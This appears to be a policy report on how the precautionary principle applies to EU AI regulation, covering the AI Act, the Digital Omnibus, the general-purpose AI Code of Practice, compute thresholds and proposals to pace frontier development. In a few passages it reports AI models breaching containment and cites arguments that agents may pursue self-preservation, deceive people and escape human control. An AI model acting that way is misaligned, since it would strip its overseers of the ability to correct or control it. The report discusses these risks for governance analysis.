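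Ebers also argues that the categories rest on too little evidence. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations instead of studying particular uses, and it acknowledged that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Scarce evidence does not by itself rule out a precautionary measure, but the Communication still requires as full a scientific evaluation as possible. A consultation on what companies, campaigners and citizens believe about hiring tools, for example, cannot replace a test of how those tools treat applicants.

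The Act's provisions for later changes are also less precautionary than they might appear. Article 6 requires "concrete and reliable evidence" before the Commission creates a new exemption from the high-risk rules. This favours protection, but the Article requires the same quality of evidence before the Commission abolishes an exemption that has proved too generous. A strictly precautionary rule would let the Commission abolish an exemption on reasonable suspicion.

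Fixing the categories in advance also means that a harmless program can fall into a listed area, and its provider must then justify an exemption, while a risky system outside the list escapes most duties. Ebers adds that the Act's broad definition of AI may put simple, predictable software under the same requirements as machine-learning systems that are much harder to predict. In the Communication's terms, this would fail to treat different situations differently. He proposes modest remedies because he thinks the Commission can correct many of the problems through guidelines, technical standards and its power to amend the list. However, he underrates an advantage of a fixed list. If officials had to assess every hiring tool individually before any duty applied, the burden of proof would return to the public.

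### Can anyone measure a harm to rights?

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, make a more fundamental objection to the Commission's 2021 proposal. They compare it with EU law on health and the environment, where judges expect regulators to establish basic facts. In the 2011 *Monsanto* case, which arose after France suspended a genetically modified maize, the EU's highest court held that a government may not base protective measures on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". It must first carry out a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow.

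They find no comparable process behind the proposal. The Commission disregarded evidence from its own consultations on several points, including whether to have one law for all sectors or separate rules for each. They conclude that "relevant risks were those the EC said they were", and they explain this by the kind of harm involved. Nobody can measure an injury to dignity or privacy the way a toxicologist can relate a dose of a chemical to the number of people who fall ill. In their account, the proposal expresses the EU's values and rights more than it responds to established facts.

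The contrast is only partial. Researchers can measure whether a hiring tool recommends 30% of men and only 15% of equally qualified women. Measurement cannot determine how large a difference society should tolerate, but the Communication leaves that kind of question to politicians for physical hazards too. The argument is strongest for harms such as loss of autonomy, which have no agreed unit or obvious threshold.

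Gasiola and colleagues try to reconcile the protection of rights with the measurement of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but they found no official method for calculating it in the 2021 impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines. They interpret the Act's classification as two balancing decisions. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose, which gives the risk that would exist without regulation. They then weigh how much a rule would reduce that risk against the burden on companies and authorities. On this reading, emotion recognition at work is generally banned but allowed for medical purposes because the purpose changes the first balance, even though the intrusion is equally serious. Gasiola and colleagues recommend putting severity first, so that a grave harm is not easily discounted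 because it is unlikely.

Even probability is ambiguous, because it depends on which event one counts. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects one applicant in a thousand, and the errors are independent. Each applicant faces a 0.1% risk, but if 2,000 people apply, the chance that the tool unfairly rejects at least one of them is about 86%. A provider could truthfully report either number, which leaves room for the manipulation that Gasiola and colleagues fear.

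Other scholars think that a risk-based law protects rights too little, however well regulators measure risk. A risk assessment usually looks at society as a whole, so a large benefit to many people can hide a serious wrong to a few. Ebers favours risk-based regulation but accepts this difficulty, and notes that any violation of a fundamental right is unlawful, however small. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, criticises lawmakers for not building the Act around key principles designed for AI. Stricter precaution would only partly satisfy these critics, because authorities could act on weaker evidence but would still decide how much risk to rights is acceptable.

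The disagreement also affects how one classifies the Act. Católica Law's *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026) describes EU digital regulation as moving away from the precautionary principle and science towards constitutional values such as democracy and fundamental rights. Teichmann sees more continuity, attributing the bans to precaution and the lighter duties to proportionality. The rules for high-risk systems support Teichmann's view in one respect, since they apply before anyone has proved that a particular product is harmful. The bans on practices that lawmakers consider wrong in themselves better fit the account of a shift towards constitutional values.

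### Review and the Digital Omnibus

Article 112 of the AI Act turns part of the Communication's rule on research and review into a timetable. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and it must evaluate the whole Act every four years. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must also develop an objective method for evaluating risk levels, which would fill the gap that Gasiola and colleagues identified. The timetable does not require anyone to fund independent research into whether hiring tools discriminate, so the reviews may depend heavily on what providers report about their own products.

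The EU's first major revision of the AI Act, a 2026 package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, delayed and narrowed parts of the law. The duties for hiring tools and other listed uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. It explained that the technical standards were late, that some member states had not yet appointed the necessary authorities, and that companies would face higher costs if they had to comply without this support. It did not argue that new research had shown the systems to be safer.

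The delay is hard to defend under the review rule, because the scientific uncertainty that might justify the duties had not changed. The Commission has a better argument under the test of costs and benefits. Companies may spend a great deal on requirements that nobody has yet explained in detail, and applicants may gain little. To complete that argument, the Commission would also have to count the harm that unregulated systems might do during the delay.

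The revision loosened parts of the Act but also introduced new prohibitions, which start on 2 December 2026 according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Delaying the duties for high-risk systems can still have lasting effects for hiring tools. Article 111 of the 2024 text largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that cut-off moves with the start date, a provider that sells its tool during the extra months may never have to show that the tool treats applicants fairly.

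## Precaution and the most capable AI models

The clearest appeal to precaution in the EU's rules on AI is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Providers of these models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In recital (g) of the Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, signatories recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess completely because scientific data are missing or poor. Systemic risks are large-scale risks that arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

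This comes close to the trigger in the Communication, but under the recital, providers should also extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. A toxicologist assessing a pesticide studies the substance as it is, while an AI provider must also consider what later models may be able to do and how many people will use them. A forecast is weaker evidence than a test, but one based on a measured trend, with its assumptions explained, is more than the "mere conjecture" that EU judges reject.

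### From a forecast to a release decision

Every signatory of the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For example, a company whose next model may give dangerous help with biology must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. It must also write scenarios of how harm might happen, such as a novice using the model to prepare a pathogen.

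The company then tests the model and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. If it cannot give a number, it may use a label such as "moderate". It compares the result with the criteria in its safety framework, which are normally measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must leave a safety margin because its tests may have missed some abilities, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards.

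If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. If not, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and it may have to restrict or withhold the model. After release, it must monitor the model's behavior and revise its report to the AI Office if its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

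The safety margin resembles toxicologists' safety factor, which the Commission classed in 2000 as ordinary scientific caution. The rule on proceeding is more clearly precautionary, because the company must justify a release and nobody has to prove the model dangerous first. The Code also limits the burden, since Recital (c) calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and a model no more dangerous than one already assessed needs less work.

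The Code differs from the Communication on who decides how much risk is acceptable. In 2000 the Commission called that decision "eminently political". Under the Code, each company assesses its own models against criteria it writes and justifies itself, so two companies could set different limits for the same danger. The AI Office supervises this process and receives the company's report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases, but the company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

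### What the law requires and who has signed

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties bind every such provider that sells in the EU. The scenarios, capability tiers, safety margins and six-monthly updates come from the Code of Practice.

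The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, having refused to sign in July 2025 on the grounds that the Code went far beyond the AI Act. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance even for signatories.

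Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Like the Communication's standard, this one does not require proof of harm.

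The AI Office has begun to use these powers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a notice of 25 November 2026, reports that the Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies have changed since. The panel of independent experts, appointed in June 2026, contributed questions.

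### A threshold that ages

The Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy to decide which models fall under Article 55. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This figure does not directly measure danger, but a provider can calculate it before anyone has tested the finished model. The presumption is precautionary because it shifts the burden of proof to the provider, which may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

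The proxy weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 operations needs 10^25 ÷ 6^t after t years:

| Time elapsed | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| At the start | 10^25 |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^24 |
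| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 2.5 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |

The last row covers roughly the period from the Act's adoption in June 2024 to December 2026. By then, the figure has fallen almost to 10^23, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start treating a model as general-purpose.

The calculation probably overstates how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A company with a hundredth of the computing power may not get the full sixfold gain.

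Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The EU's threshold of 10^25 has therefore remained more useful than a threshold of 10^26 would have.

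The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a cheap new model that only equals the best of 2024 may no longer qualify. This relative definition makes sense if the concern is unfamiliar abilities at the frontier, but it makes less sense for weapons, because help with building one is just as dangerous when it comes from a cheaper model.

The Commission can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but that would also catch more small companies and harmless models. Direct measures of capability have problems too. Pretraining loss, one candidate, measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that it does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming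 harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Counting operations remains a reasonable first filter if the Commission reviews the threshold regularly and uses its power to designate models below it.

### The case for more precaution

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code, wants precaution to influence what companies build as well as how they test it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that current training methods may produce AI agents with unintended goals, including self-preservation. A sufficiently capable agent might deceive people to pursue those goals, and people might never regain control. Since nobody can rule this out, they invoke the precautionary principle in favour of a safer alternative they call "Scientist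 AI". It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could also check what agents plan to do.

The argument fits the Communication better than a demand for a ban alone would, because the Commission listed safer substitutes among the milder options. The argument's weak point is that the substitute is unproven. Companies sell agents because customers want AI to carry out tasks, and a system that only answers questions may not replace those agents.

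Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the probability is above zero. The harm would be irreversible. The three law professors regard precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with states' duty under human rights law to protect life. They conclude that governments may not wait for scientific certainty before regulating.

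The professors' premise about international law is contestable, as the hormones dispute showed. A probability of extinction above zero is also not enough to trigger the precautionary principle under the Communication, so the professors need evidence of how the harm could happen. Recent cases in which models breached containment provide some evidence of loss of control, though they do not show that extinction is likely. The professors also complain that the AI Act does not directly address the risk of extinction. The Code partly meets that complaint by requiring signatories to examine loss of control.

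On 16 November 2026, two of the Commission's advisory bodies, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, also warned in a joint statement that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). They want the EU to keep its existing laws strong, let low-risk uses advance quickly, and demand stronger testing and human oversight where AI is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse. Their abstract calls this approach "proportionate" and "risk-based" and does not name the precautionary principle, but the emphasis on irreversible effects is close to precautionary reasoning.

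Their most useful recommendation is that Europe should be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that develop it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, shows why. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outsiders could not check them properly. The Code gives the AI Office better access, since signatories must generally submit their reports without redactions, but the office still needs enough experts to judge what it receives.

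### Draghi's objection and the case for resilience

The most influential economic criticism came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi complained that many EU technology laws take a precautionary approach, "dictating specific business practices ex ante to avert potential risks ex post". His example was the AI Act's computing threshold, which some of the best models already exceeded.

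That example is weak because lawmakers intended the threshold to catch the most capable models. The duties also fall on few companies, most of them large. Draghi's wider concern about the combined cost of many digital laws is harder to answer, and the Communication would require authorities to weigh that cost. A year later, Draghi acknowledged that the Code had clarified companies' responsibilities, and called instead for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI systems until the rules' drawbacks were better understood. The Digital Omnibus has since delayed those rules. Draghi's argument was a kind of precaution against the uncertain harms of regulation, and it has the difficulty Sunstein identified, because the pause may cause harm too.

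Other critics think precaution is the wrong way to regulate this technology. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that the EU's framework was designed for older AI that finds patterns in large datasets. It said models such as ChatGPT work differently, so rules for specific applications would probably control their risks better than general rules. The argument has some force because people ask a chatbot for almost anything, while a drug has a defined use that a company can test in a trial.

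Rules for applications suit a medical chatbot, whose developer can test it on medical questions. They do little about someone who asks a general model for help with a cyberattack, because nobody registers that use as an application. The Code, written after this criticism, addresses part of it by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and monitoring after release. Most providers of high-risk applications assess their own systems, and general-purpose models need no approval, although AEI also described a strict approval process for high-risk applications.

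The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that precaution suits AI badly because people can rarely identify its risks before they use it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, banks can improve their defences against fraud, and software companies can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Such defences work whichever model an attacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that restricting who may build powerful models would leave a few companies in control, so that one failure could affect everyone.

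Resilience works when people survive the first failure and learn from it. Bengio worries about a failure that nobody can reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Bengio and these critics therefore disagree largely about speed and reversibility. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the case for relying on resilience weakens.

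In practice the two approaches overlap. The Code's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers would strengthen resilience as well as precaution. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with forecasters who expect much faster change, and both groups supported transparency and auditing. Defences take time to build, so even advocates of resilience have a reason to consider slowing the most dangerous kinds of development.

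### Testing a 60-to-90-day wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a slowdown in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls for American legislation to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human understanding, though he rejects a general pause. One measure is a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

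The Communication does not bind American lawmakers, and the following application of its five tests is this report's own. The trigger for precaution is arguably met, because Amodei identifies a specific danger and METR's work at Anthropic shows that even researchers with unusual access remain unsure how to interpret the evidence.

Proportionality is the hardest test. The wait of 60 to 90 days is much milder than a general pause, because the company could still sell the new model and use older ones for research. Risk assessments and outside evaluators, which Amodei also proposes, would restrict the company even less, but they might not finish before the new model had begun to improve the next one. Nobody can say whether the wait is long enough until a political authority chooses a level of protection. Amodei wants to make the risks "very small" and accepts that they can never be zero. That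 is consistent with the Communication, but it doesn't specify a level of protection.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomes the wait but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about Anthropic's own version. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. If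 society's chosen level of protection requires a reliable method of controlling such systems, the longer wait is probably too short as well. It could be proportionate if the aim is to give evaluators time to finish their tests.

The wait could fail the non-discrimination test if it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's version does. A company whose new model only caught up with its rivals could use it for research immediately, even though it might pose the same danger. Lawmakers could justify the difference if evaluators had already studied equivalent models, but not by assuming that such a model was safe.

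Under the consistency principle, the closest comparison is a clinical trial in which researchers give a new drug to a few people and watch for harm before increasing the dose. They increase it only when the results are acceptable, however long that takes. A fixed waiting period for AI models would end even if evaluators had found a serious problem. Amodei partly solves this by also proposing that the government be able to block dangerous training or internal use. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A waiting period has the advantage that inspectors can check a date more easily than a claim of safety.

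The test of costs and benefits requires a fuller analysis than these estimates provide. Lifland calculates the delay but not how much danger it would remove. Delay would also slow progress in medicine and might let less careful developers abroad catch up, which would be a new risk as well as a commercial loss. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. His company gains from being trusted and loses if rivals catch up, so it should not be the only source for that judgement.

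The proposal nearly passes the review test, because the first waiting period is explicitly a starting point and evaluators inside the companies would produce new evidence. However, Amodei would let the agency lengthen the wait and does not mention shortening it. Under the Communication, lawmakers would also have to let the agency shorten or abolish the wait if research showed that people could supervise self-improving systems safely.
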